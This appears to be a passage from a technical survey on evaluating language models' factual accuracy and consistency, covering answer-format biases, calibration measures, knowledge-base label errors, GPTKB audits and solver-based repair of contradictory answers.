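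Swapping the order of the options is a simple way to test whether a model prefers a word or a position. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) does this with 1,218 statements about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" to 74% of them when "true" was option A and to 98.5% when it was option B, so it favoured the word. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose option A for 79% of the statements in one order and 85% in the other, so it favoured the position. It gave the same true-or-false answer in both orders for only 36% of the statements.

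In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models share the human habit of agreeing with survey questions. The study asked five models about legal texts in several ways. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", even when "no" means agreement, but the published counts fit another explanation better. The table gives GPT-4o's answers to 3,394 English questions, using the validity of a contract clause as the example.

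| Question | Answer that denies validity | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clause valid or void? | Void | 37% |
| Is the clause valid? | No | 63% |
| Do you disagree that the clause is valid? | Yes | 57% |

If GPT-4o favoured the word "no", it should have answered "yes" to the last question less than 37% of the time. Instead, it denied validity more often in both yes-or-no versions, as did the other four models. The models seem to lean against the statement rather than towards a particular word. Braun compares "no" in the last question with "void" in the neutral one, although the two have opposite meanings. The neutral question always names the accepting option first, so a preference for the first option may also explain part of the difference.

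Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) reports a bias towards "false" on financial claims, and *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) finds a "yes" bias that reverses for claims about what must be the case. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, the language and the kind of statement, and a tester cannot correct for it without measuring it.

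### Rewording the question

Ordinary changes in wording affect average scores only slightly. Hasan and colleagues asked their questions in five positive forms, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?", and the average accuracy of the 29 models stayed between 68% and 71%.

Some negative forms had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 79% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 18% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". The forms are logically equivalent, but people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to ask for agreement, and a model that answers "yes" may be responding to that meaning. This ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues note, is a good reason to keep such questions out of a test of factual knowledge.

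The average can also stay steady while many answers change. Hagström and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA-65B was much less reliable across all paraphrases of a fact than on a single wording. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in newer models. They gave each model a shuffled list of comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked a yes-or-no question about two of the people. In an equivalent version, they reworded some of the comparisons, for example as "Bob is behind Amy".

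The wording affected GPT-5-mini's answers, even though its overall accuracy was similar on the original questions (70%) and the equivalent ones (72%). It got both versions right in only 55% of the pairs and exactly one right in 33%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 71% when the original questions used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

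Reasoning before answering removed most of the instability. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79% of the time without reasoning, 96% with a little and over 99% with a lot. On the longest lists, with 2,048 people, agreement was only 67% even with high reasoning effort, though those questions were also presented differently. Current reasoning models are probably more consistent on "Is an albatross a bird?" because it is much shorter, but an ordering task does not measure that directly.

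### The first token and the written reply

Two testers can ask the same model the same question and record different answers if one looks at the probabilities of the label words as the next token and the other reads the reply the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *My Answer is C*, using six models from 2023 trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for five of them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

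| Model | The two readings differ | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token method takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, even if the model is more likely to begin with "Sure". For Llama 2 7B, this answer differed from the one the model wrote on half of the questions, but accuracy differed by only 6 points. On opinion questions, the two answers differed up to 66% of the time, partly because the model often refused to answer.

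Worked examples can make the problem worse. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method recorded "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, but the model's written answers were more evenly spread across the options. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options and found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise finds written answers more robust and warns against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

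Calanzone and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a reply that begins with "Sure" as undetermined, instead of assigning the model an answer it would not have written. In their LLaMA experiments, they let the model generate up to four tokens.

Reading the model's written reply and taking its most probable first token should rarely give different answers to binary questions if the model follows instructions well. Braun told five models to answer with one word, and 99.4% of about 153,000 yes-or-no replies contained only "yes" or "no". With greedy decoding, such a reply is also the most probable first token. But Hasan and colleagues had to restrict Qwen3 4B to the two label words because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies did not comply. DeepSeek-R1 7B, with its reasoning switched off, gave neither answer 62% of the time.

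### P(True)

A tester who wants a degree of confidence instead of a verdict can use P(True), the probability that a model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that large models were well calibrated on true-or-false questions in a suitable format. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are true.

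Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested P(True) on smaller, more recent models. Their prompt gives a statement and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False". They also tested a rescaled version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

They used three measures. The expected calibration error sorts the statements into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its statements that are true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 or 0), so a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A leaning towards "yes" does not affect AUROC if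 it leaves the ranking of the statements unchanged.

### Comparing how likely the statement is

Srey and colleagues' own method turns the question around. It measures how probable the statement itself is after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same words with "false". If the first probability is higher, the comparison counts as evidence for the statement. A rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels out. The evidence for a statement $y$ with $L$ tokens is

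$$\hat{E}(y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\log q(y \mid z_1^{(k)}) - \log q(y \mid z_0^{(k)})}{L}$$

where $q$ is the probability from the model, and $z_1^{(k)}$ and $z_0^{(k)}$ are the "true" and "false" introductions in the $k$-th of five wordings. A second step turns the evidence into a confidence:

$$\hat{\eta}(y) = \sigma(\hat{E}(y) + \alpha), \qquad \alpha = \ln\frac{\text{share of true statements}}{\text{share of false statements}}$$

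Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence for "an albatross is a bird" is 0.3. If half of the test statements are true, $\alpha$ is 0 and the confidence is 0.57. If one in ten is true, $\alpha$ is about −2.2 and the confidence is 0.13.

The experiments covered 12 models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training. The 48,680 statements were in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The first three columns of figures are averages over the languages.

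| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | AUROC, English | AUROC, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 | 0.618 | 0.543 |
| P(True), rescaled | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.640 |
| Contrastive method | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 | 0.778 | 0.581 |

The contrastive method has the lowest calibration error, but it ranks statements no better on average than the rescaled P(True). Its Brier score is also close to 0.25, the score for giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Dividing by $L$ makes the evidence small and keeps the confidence near 0.5, which produces a low calibration error when half of the statements are true. In Hindi, the method's calibration error was only 0.060, although it barely separated true statements from false ones.

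The method also needs the right value of $\alpha$. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% but left $\alpha$ at 0, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. With the correct $\alpha$, it fell to as low as 0.04. The statements used by Calanzone and colleagues would need this correction, because about one in ten is true.

Formatting the prompt as a chat also made a large difference. The rescaled P(True) had an AUROC of 0.782 for base models with plain text, but 0.550 for instruction-trained models with a chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's message from the reply. The contrastive method's AUROC fell less, from 0.736 to 0.652. Neither method is better in every setting, and the contrastive one requires the probability of every token in a given text, which many commercial services do not provide.

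### What others need to reproduce a score

Calanzone and colleagues published their prompts and the scores for each format, so readers can find the problems with the averages and the worked examples. Park and colleagues describe exactly how they read an answer: a program takes the label between two answer tags, ignores capital letters and scores any other reply as wrong. For someone else to reproduce a factual consistency score, a paper needs to state:

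- the exact version of the model, and whether the test used a chat template
- the full prompt, including worked examples and the order of the options
- the label words, and whether the program read token probabilities or the written reply
- the decoding settings, the amount of reasoning allowed and the number of runs
- the number of undetermined answers and their effect on the score
- the source of the false statements
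- the score for each prompt format, as well as any average
- the numbers of true and false statements, and the accuracy on each group

With the last item, readers can work out what the model would score on a different mix. If $a$ is the accuracy on true statements, $b$ the accuracy on false ones and $\pi$ the share of true statements, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi a + (1-\pi)b, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi a}{\pi a + \pi + (1-\pi)(1-b)}$$

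## Where the facts come from and how models score against them

In a large test, programs derive most of the recorded truth values from rules, copy them from other knowledge bases or produce them by altering true statements. Nobody has checked these values one by one, so when a model's answer differs from the recorded value, the model is sometimes right.

### How BeliefBank got its labels

Calanzone and colleagues take their statements from BeliefBank, a collection of true and false sentences about animals and plants. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, describe how they built it from two older resources. One is ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts such as (dog, HasA, tail). The other is WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges nouns by category. They worked in five steps:

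1. They chose 121 general concepts, such as "dog" and "mammal", that occur more than 100 times in ConceptNet. They left out clearly ambiguous words such as "bat".
2. They turned ConceptNet triples about these concepts into rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and removed incorrect rules by hand. This left 1,836 rules.
3. They added 388 pairs of concepts that exclude each other, such as "dog" and "bird". For this they assumed that two categories directly under the same heading never overlap.
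4. They put an animal or plant, such as "poodle", in place of X in every rule. They then labelled by hand the statements that no other statement implies, such as "a poodle is a dog".
5. A program applied the rules to these labels. Since a poodle is a dog, "a poodle has a tail" became true and "a poodle is a bird" became false.

Kassner and colleagues repeated the last two steps for 85 animals and plants. They report 12,525 statements, an average of 147 for each animal or plant, but the figure in later papers that use the dataset is 12,636. Because some of the rules have exceptions, Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver", as opposed to the "gold" labels that people assign directly.

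Even a few wrong labels lower the F1 score of a model that answers every statement correctly. Suppose a test has 100 statements labeled true and 900 labeled false, and 5 of the "true" labels and 9 of the "false" ones are wrong. The model would match 98.6% of the labels, but its F1 score would be only 0.93.

The statements are also less independent than their number suggests. A model that has not learned what a poodle is will probably get many of the poodle statements wrong together. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of statements by

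$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of statements per animal or plant and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors within such a group. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, the divisor would be 8.3, and the 12,525 statements would give about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

### Nine false statements for each true one

An animal belongs to a few categories and not to many others, so most of the statements in BeliefBank are false. Kassner and colleagues mention the imbalance without giving a ratio. The data that later papers use has about nine false statements for every true one.

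Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw-Large, a question-answering model that Calanzone and colleagues also used later. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Kassner and colleagues conclude that most of its errors were false statements it accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom".

This is correct, but the 54% precision makes Macaw look worse at rejecting false statements than it was. There were nine false statements for each true one, so these figures mean it rejected about 91% of the false ones. The table shows what the same behaviour would score on 1,000 statements with two different mixes of true and false ones.

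| | One statement in ten true | Half of the statements true |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 98 of 100 | 490 of 500 |
| False statements accepted | 83 of 900 | 46 of 500 |
| Precision | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 94.4% |

The calculated F1 of 0.70 is close to the 0.69 that Kassner and colleagues report. They chose F1 over accuracy because of the imbalance.

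### False statements made by swapping

Most knowledge bases have no rules about which categories exclude each other, so testers usually make a false statement by replacing the object of a true one. For example, they turn (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) into (Marie Curie, born in, Vienna). The result depends heavily on how they choose the replacement.

Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 40% of the people in a test. For everyone else, it accepts any city and rejects anything that is not a place. If the tester makes false statements by replacing each birthplace with a random entry from the whole knowledge base, most will be like "Marie Curie was born in chemistry". The model rejects all of these and accepts all the true statements, so it scores close to 100% without knowing most of the birthplaces. If every replacement is another city, the test does measure that knowledge. The model then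 rejects only the false statements about the 40% of people whose birthplaces it knows, and its accuracy on an equal mix of true and false statements falls to 70%.

Absurd statements are not always easy for real models, as Macaw's answer about the poodle shows. In Park and colleagues' SWORD experiments, models usually did at least as well on plausible replacements as on random ones. A tester therefore can't assume that random replacements raise the score, and should report results for both kinds.

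A swapped statement can also be true. If a knowledge base lists only Poland as Marie Curie's country of citizenship, a program might replace it with France and label the result false. A model that correctly answers "true" is then marked wrong because the label is wrong.

As a simple precaution, evaluators can discard any swapped statement that the knowledge base lists as true. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar filter for a related task, where a program ranks candidates for the missing part of a triple. Evaluators first remove the other known correct answers, so the program does not lose points for ranking one of them highest. But such filters cannot remove true statements that the knowledge base lacks.

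Harder swaps are more likely to produce a statement that is labelled false but is actually true. Suppose a person has a second citizenship that the knowledge base does not list. A replacement picked at random from 200 countries has a one in 200 chance of being that country. If the tester picks at random from the five countries where the person has lived to make the test harder, and the second citizenship is one of them, the chance is one in five.

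The risk is smallest for relations that allow only one object, such as place of birth. A person born in Warsaw was not born in Vienna, whatever else the knowledge base leaves out. For other relations, people have to check the list of objects. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators checked whether every Wikidata entry was true, listed all the valid objects and matched names to the right people and things. They repeated this until a spot check found no errors, which took two rounds.

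### Errors in the knowledge base

*Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) points out that volunteers can enter wrong facts in Wikidata by mistake or as vandalism. Turning a correct entry into a question can introduce further problems. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports a check of its 2,000 questions, which were generated from triples. The check found 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia did not support, and these were replaced. If they had stayed in, even a model with perfect knowledge could have lost up to 10 points.

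Errors in the knowledge base matter more as models improve. Let $a$ be the share of statements that a model judges correctly and $e$ the share of recorded values that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the knowledge base on a share of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term covers statements that the model and the knowledge base both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong, since they agree on these too. The table assumes that 5% of the recorded values are wrong, which is about the upper limit of the estimate for YAGO2.

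| Statements the model judges correctly | Match with the knowledge base | Mismatches in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% |

Nearly all of a weak model's mismatches with the knowledge base are the model's own mistakes, but most of a very good model's are errors in the knowledge base, so a tester should look at them individually before drawing conclusions. The model's errors and the knowledge base's are probably not fully independent, because both may come from the same Wikipedia page. When they do, the test counts the model's wrong answer as correct.

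A program cannot find most of these errors by looking at the knowledge base alone. If the knowledge base gives the wrong town as someone's birthplace, this usually contradicts no other entry. *AgentKGV* (2026) makes this point about methods that use only the graph's structure, and searches documents for evidence instead. One search is often not enough, because a document may word the fact differently from the triple.

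A language model can help estimate how accurate a knowledge base is, even if the model's verdicts are unreliable. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) uses model verdicts to sort triples into groups, and people then check a sample from each group. Suppose a model calls 90% of the triples in a knowledge base true and 10% false. People find that 97% of the sampled triples in the first group are correct, and 60% in the second. The estimated accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.933$.

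The model was wrong about more than half of the triples it called false, but this does not bias the estimate, because only the human checks count as evidence of truth. The grouping makes the estimate more precise, so in this example people can check about 20% fewer triples than with simple random sampling and get the same precision. Marchesin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on six knowledge bases with more than 20 million triples in total.

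### Facts that change

Bulgaria joined the eurozone in January 2026. A knowledge base from 2025 would correctly have recorded "Bulgaria is in the eurozone" as false, but a tester who uses it today would mark a model wrong for answering "true". Checking the knowledge base for contradictions would not reveal the problem, since it can be out of date and still consistent, as *Research Trends for the Interplay between Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2024) notes.

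The reverse happens when the knowledge base is current but the model's training data ended in 2025. The model will probably answer "false", which is wrong today and will mislead users who rely on it. But the mismatch reflects the age of the training data, not a failure to recall something the model learned. The question "Was Bulgaria in the eurozone in June 2025?" avoids both problems because its answer is fixed.

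How much changing facts matter depends on the subjects. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) sorted 100 random Wikipedia subjects by how likely their facts were to change. For 46%, such as historical events and chemical compounds, nothing would change. Change was unlikely for another 29% and likely for 25%, which included young public figures. Before testing models on seen knowledge, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to find and remove questions whose answers vary over time. This makes the score fairer but leaves out a kind of question users often ask.

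### Rules with exceptions

"Birds can fly" is true if it means that birds typically fly and false if it means that all birds do. A model that answers "false" may have learned exceptions such as penguins and applied the strict reading. Its answer then disagrees with the knowledge base because the statement is ambiguous. "Most birds can fly" and "all birds can fly" each have a clear truth value.

The problem is worse when a program uses such a rule to make labels. A rule that birds can fly would mark "a penguin can fly" as true. A model that correctly answers "false" would then be counted as factually inconsistent and score lower on that statement than a model that overgeneralises and answers "true".

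BeliefBank's rules have weights, which are penalties for breaking them, but the weights do not reflect how many exceptions each rule has. Kassner and colleagues tuned only two values for the whole dataset, using a separate set of 1,072 statements about seven animals and plants. One value applies to rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and to pairs of concepts that exclude each other. The other applies to reversed rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or...". The dataset's statements are labeled only true or false, with no indication of which labels are doubtful.

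### Asking models to judge triples

Many earlier benchmarks required the model to supply the missing part of a triple instead of judging whether the triple is true. Head-to-Tail (2024), for example, has about 18,000 questions on subjects ranging from very popular to obscure.

*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses a prompt containing a statement and instructions for the model to answer "Yes, the statement is true" or "No, the statement is false" if it knows, and "I don't know" otherwise. For Google's Gemma models, the prompt also starts the reply with "The answer is", which makes an off-topic opening less likely.

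In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge triples from DBpedia, YAGO and FactBench. DBpedia is a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, and FactBench is an older set of correct and incorrect facts in English, German and French. The models answered from memory, with documents from a search, or as a group whose verdicts the researchers combined. Searching helped only in some cases and took more computing power. Groups did not consistently do better than single models.

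Only the answers from memory measure factual consistency as Calanzone and colleagues define it. When the prompt includes documents, the score also depends on whether the search found the right page and whether the model read it correctly. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) examines this difference on FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims that can be checked against DBpedia. It compares language models with smaller neural networks and with a simple classifier that uses 29 hand-made features.

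A fixed list of triples also becomes less useful once it is public, since later models may have been trained on the answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) generates new questions from randomly chosen parts of a knowledge graph for each evaluation. It first sets aside replies that express uncertainty, then checks whether the rest describe the right person or thing, and finally whether the individual facts are correct. This distinguishes a model that confuses two people from one that has the right person but the wrong date.

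The clearest separate scores for true and false triples are still those from Park and colleagues' SWORD experiments.

### Checking what a model states on its own

All these tests cover only facts that a tester thought to include. The alternative is to let the model produce statements and then check them. An early version of this idea was to have the model fill gaps in an existing knowledge base. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision, so about 2.7 million of the additions would have been wrong.

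The GPTKB project builds a whole knowledge base from a model's statements, and has produced three versions. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) built the first with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 27 hours. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) built the second from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined that version's accuracy. The third, GPTKB 2.0, contains 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1.

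The table compares samples from each version with evidence from the web. "Plausible" means the evidence fits the statement but does not confirm it.

| Version and model | Triples | Judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5, GPT-4.1 | 100 million | Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 5.5% | not used | 19.5% |
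| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | people | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | a model with web search | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The share of true statements tripled between the first version and the third, partly because the judge could settle more of the statements. In the first version, the judge saw only five short search results for each statement and could not settle most of them. If we leave out these undecided statements, which were labelled "plausible", 79% of the rest were true in the first version, 79% in the second and 97% in the third. By this measure, the second version was no more accurate than the first, though the judge could settle more of its statements. The undecided statements may well be wrong more often than the others, so 79% is probably too high for the first version.

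Scores differ between models even when the method stays the same. In a comparison on similar numbers of subjects, the judge confirmed 38% of statements from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

How a study labels undecided statements can change its conclusion. *LLMpedia* (2026), a related project that has a model write encyclopedia articles, sorts statements into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. Some older methods have only two labels, supported and not supported. With two labels, 69% of the first GPTKB would have counted as unsupported, although the judge found only 8% false or implausible.

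Checking against Wikidata alone would have settled even fewer cases. Hu and colleagues looked up 2,000 subjects from the first GPTKB and found no Wikidata entry for 69.5% of them. For GPTKB 2.0, they checked subjects missing from Wikidata and could verify 90.5% of them on the web. They found no evidence for 4.6%, compared with 2.0% in a sample of all subjects. Absence from Wikidata is therefore a weak sign that a model has invented something.

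Some errors in these knowledge bases come from the software around the model. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong, as when GPT-4.1 linked William McKinley to the wrong congressional district in Ohio. In nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had a strange relation, probably because a program had merged relations with similar names. For example, one triple gives the "method" of a television series as a code that is really its number in a film database. The model had probably produced a correct statement that the program then made wrong.

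Ambiguous names caused similar errors. When Hu and colleagues treated every name as a separate thing, their data contained 365 members of the eurozone. After GPTKB 2.0 merged different names for the same country and separated different things with the same name, 30 remained. The correct number is 21, and part of the excess comes from counting some countries and their governments separately.

Ghosh and colleagues also compare v1.5's 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU exam questions, and conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than benchmarks suggest. The two figures are hard to compare because MMLU offers a choice of four answers and covers different subjects. The paper's results by topic also need caution. Politics had the highest share of false statements, 27.3%, and no plausible ones, which Ghosh and colleagues link to polarised political debate. But the percentages for politics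 match 8 true and 3 false statements out of 11, so the sample may have been very small.

Unlike a test of factual consistency, GPTKB contains almost only statements that the model generated as true, so it can't show whether the model would reject false ones. Macaw, for example, would have done well on a check of only the true statements in BeliefBank, but it also accepted "a poodle is a bathroom".

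A missing statement also doesn't mean that the model would deny it. In v1.5, even for the relation "spouse", only 16% of triples appeared in both directions. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction in 100 cases, it gave the right name in only 9. A model that cannot produce a name might still answer "yes" to "Is A married to B?", because the question supplies the name.

### Supported, undecided and contradicted statements

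Giordano and Razniewski compare models more fairly, because they use the same subjects, evidence and judge for all of them. In September and October 2026, they asked 20 models, none from the newest generation, to list all the facts they could about 500 random subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then judged whether the most relevant passages supported a statement, contradicted it or left it undecided.

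The table shows seven of the models. The fourth column of figures leaves out the undecided statements, and the last gives the share of facts in the evidence that also appeared in the model's list.

| Model | Supported | Undecided | Contradicted | Contradicted, of those decided | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 26.3% | 2.8% | 4% | 25.0% |
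| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 28.2% | 4.7% | 7% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 9% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 37.3% | 18.2% | 29% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 56.7% | 4.1% | 9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7% | 70.3% | 8.0% | 27% | 22.8% |

Across all 20 models, the evidence contradicted 7.0% of the statements and left 43.8% undecided. Many undecided statements reflect gaps in the evidence. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, but the passages gave its location only as Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 documents contained on average 41% of the information in 200 documents. An undecided statement therefore counts as a mistake only if someone finds evidence against it.

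Contradicted statements are better evidence of errors. GPT-5.4, for example, gave the wrong architect and town for a historic house. But the judge agreed with people on only 83% of a small sample, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

A model can also raise its supported share by producing fewer statements. GPT-5 Nano has the highest share in the table but covered less than a tenth of the facts. Similarly, when the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, it produced 23 statements per subject instead of 11, and its supported share fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. The contradicted share hardly changed (5.5% and 5.0%), so the fall came from a larger share of statements that the evidence did not settle. A test with a fixed list of true-or-false statements avoids this problem because the model doesn't determine which statements are scored.

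The strictness of the evidence also explains part of the gap between this study and GPTKB. In a smaller experiment with nine OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 had the highest supported share, at 86%. GPT-5.1 must therefore have scored below 86%, compared with the 94.5% that people judged true in GPTKB 2.0. The two studies also used different subjects, which probably explains some of the gap too.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "National Archive of Future Events". GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. These errors clearly come from the models, although some of the things, such as the "iPhone 19 Pro", may later exist.

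## Experiments on matching the facts and avoiding contradictions

Scoring a model's factual consistency requires a knowledge base with the right answers, but if the model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and no knowledge base is needed to show it. Researchers have also tried to make models more accurate by removing contradictions. This has worked in several experiments, but some methods made a model more consistent without making it more accurate, or the other way round.

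### What a contradiction proves

Most of the experiments use the negation and implication rules described earlier: a model should accept exactly one of a statement $f$ and its negation $\tilde{f}$, and should not accept a statement while rejecting one that it implies. With $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", Calanzone and colleagues write them as

$$z_f \oplus z_{\tilde{f}} \iff (z_f \wedge \neg z_{\tilde{f}}) \vee (\neg z_f \wedge z_{\tilde{f}})$$

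$$(z_{f_1} \rightarrow z_{f_2}) \iff (\neg z_{f_1} \vee z_{f_2})$$

Suppose the recorded truth values obey a rule, and a model matches all the recorded values that the rule mentions. The model's truth values are then the same as the recorded ones, so they obey the rule too. It follows that if a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them differs from the record. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, prove this for negations and for statements joined by "and" and "or". (They are a different group from the one that audited GPTKB v1.5.)

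For a statement and its negation, we can turn this into a limit on accuracy. If a model gives both the same answer, exactly one answer is wrong. If it gives them opposite answers, either both are right or both are wrong. Let $c$ be the share of pairs with opposite answers and $a$ the accuracy over all the answers. Then

$$a \le \frac{1+c}{2}$$

and the difference between the two sides is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. For example, LLaMA-2 7B had a negation score of 0.34 in Calanzone and colleagues' tests. If all its answers were definite, it can't have been right on more than 67% of the statements and negations together.

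Implications give a weaker lower limit on the number of errors because they often share statements. Suppose a model accepts "an albatross is a bird" but denies that an albatross is an animal, an organism or a living thing. It has broken three rules, but changing its first answer would satisfy all three, so the broken rules guarantee only one error. The model has actually made three. In general, the number of errors is at least the smallest number of answers that would have to change for all the answers to obey the rules.

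This limit holds only if the rules are true. For example, the rule that birds can fly would make a correct answer about penguins look wrong.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can avoid contradictions and still be wrong, because most rules allow several combinations of answers and only one matches the facts. For example, a model that answers "false" to "An albatross is a bird" and "true" to "An albatross is not a bird" obeys the negation rule, but both answers are wrong.

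Ghosh and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested LLaMA-2 13B on pairs of logically equivalent statements, such as "not (p or q)" and "not p and not q". The model labeled practically all of them true, so its consistency was 100%. Its accuracy was 25%, because such a statement is true only if p and q are both false, which is one combination in four. On "not (p and q)", which is true in three combinations out of four, its accuracy was 75%.

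A model can also be consistently wrong without giving the same answer every time. Ghosh and colleagues wrote negations by hand for 800 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, and gave Gemma-2B each claim or negation along with five related claims. The model gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation in 95% of the pairs, so its accuracy could have been as high as 97.5%. It was 73%, which means the model must have got both answers wrong in about a quarter of the pairs. Further training raised its accuracy to 95% but its consistency only to 96%.

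In the FEVER results, someone without an answer key would have found contradictions in only 5% of Gemma-2B's pairs and missed most of its errors. Cheng and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that people can verify a logically consistent model's answers without complicated benchmarks.

### Repairing answers with a solver

If a model contradicts itself, a program can change some of its answers to make them consistent. Kassner and colleagues did this in 2021 with Macaw-Large and the BeliefBank dataset. They stored Macaw's answers and its confidence in each, then ran a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for the set of truth values with the lowest total penalty. There is a penalty for each broken rule and each changed answer, and the penalty for changing an answer is larger if Macaw was confident in it.

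In one real case, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The rules are that trees are plants and that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is 1, and Macaw's confidence was 0.9 for "a pine is a tree", 0.9 for "a pine is a plant" and 0.6 for "a pine is a vertebrate".

| Answers the solver changes to "false" | Penalty for changes | Penalty for broken rules | Total |
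|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plant and tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

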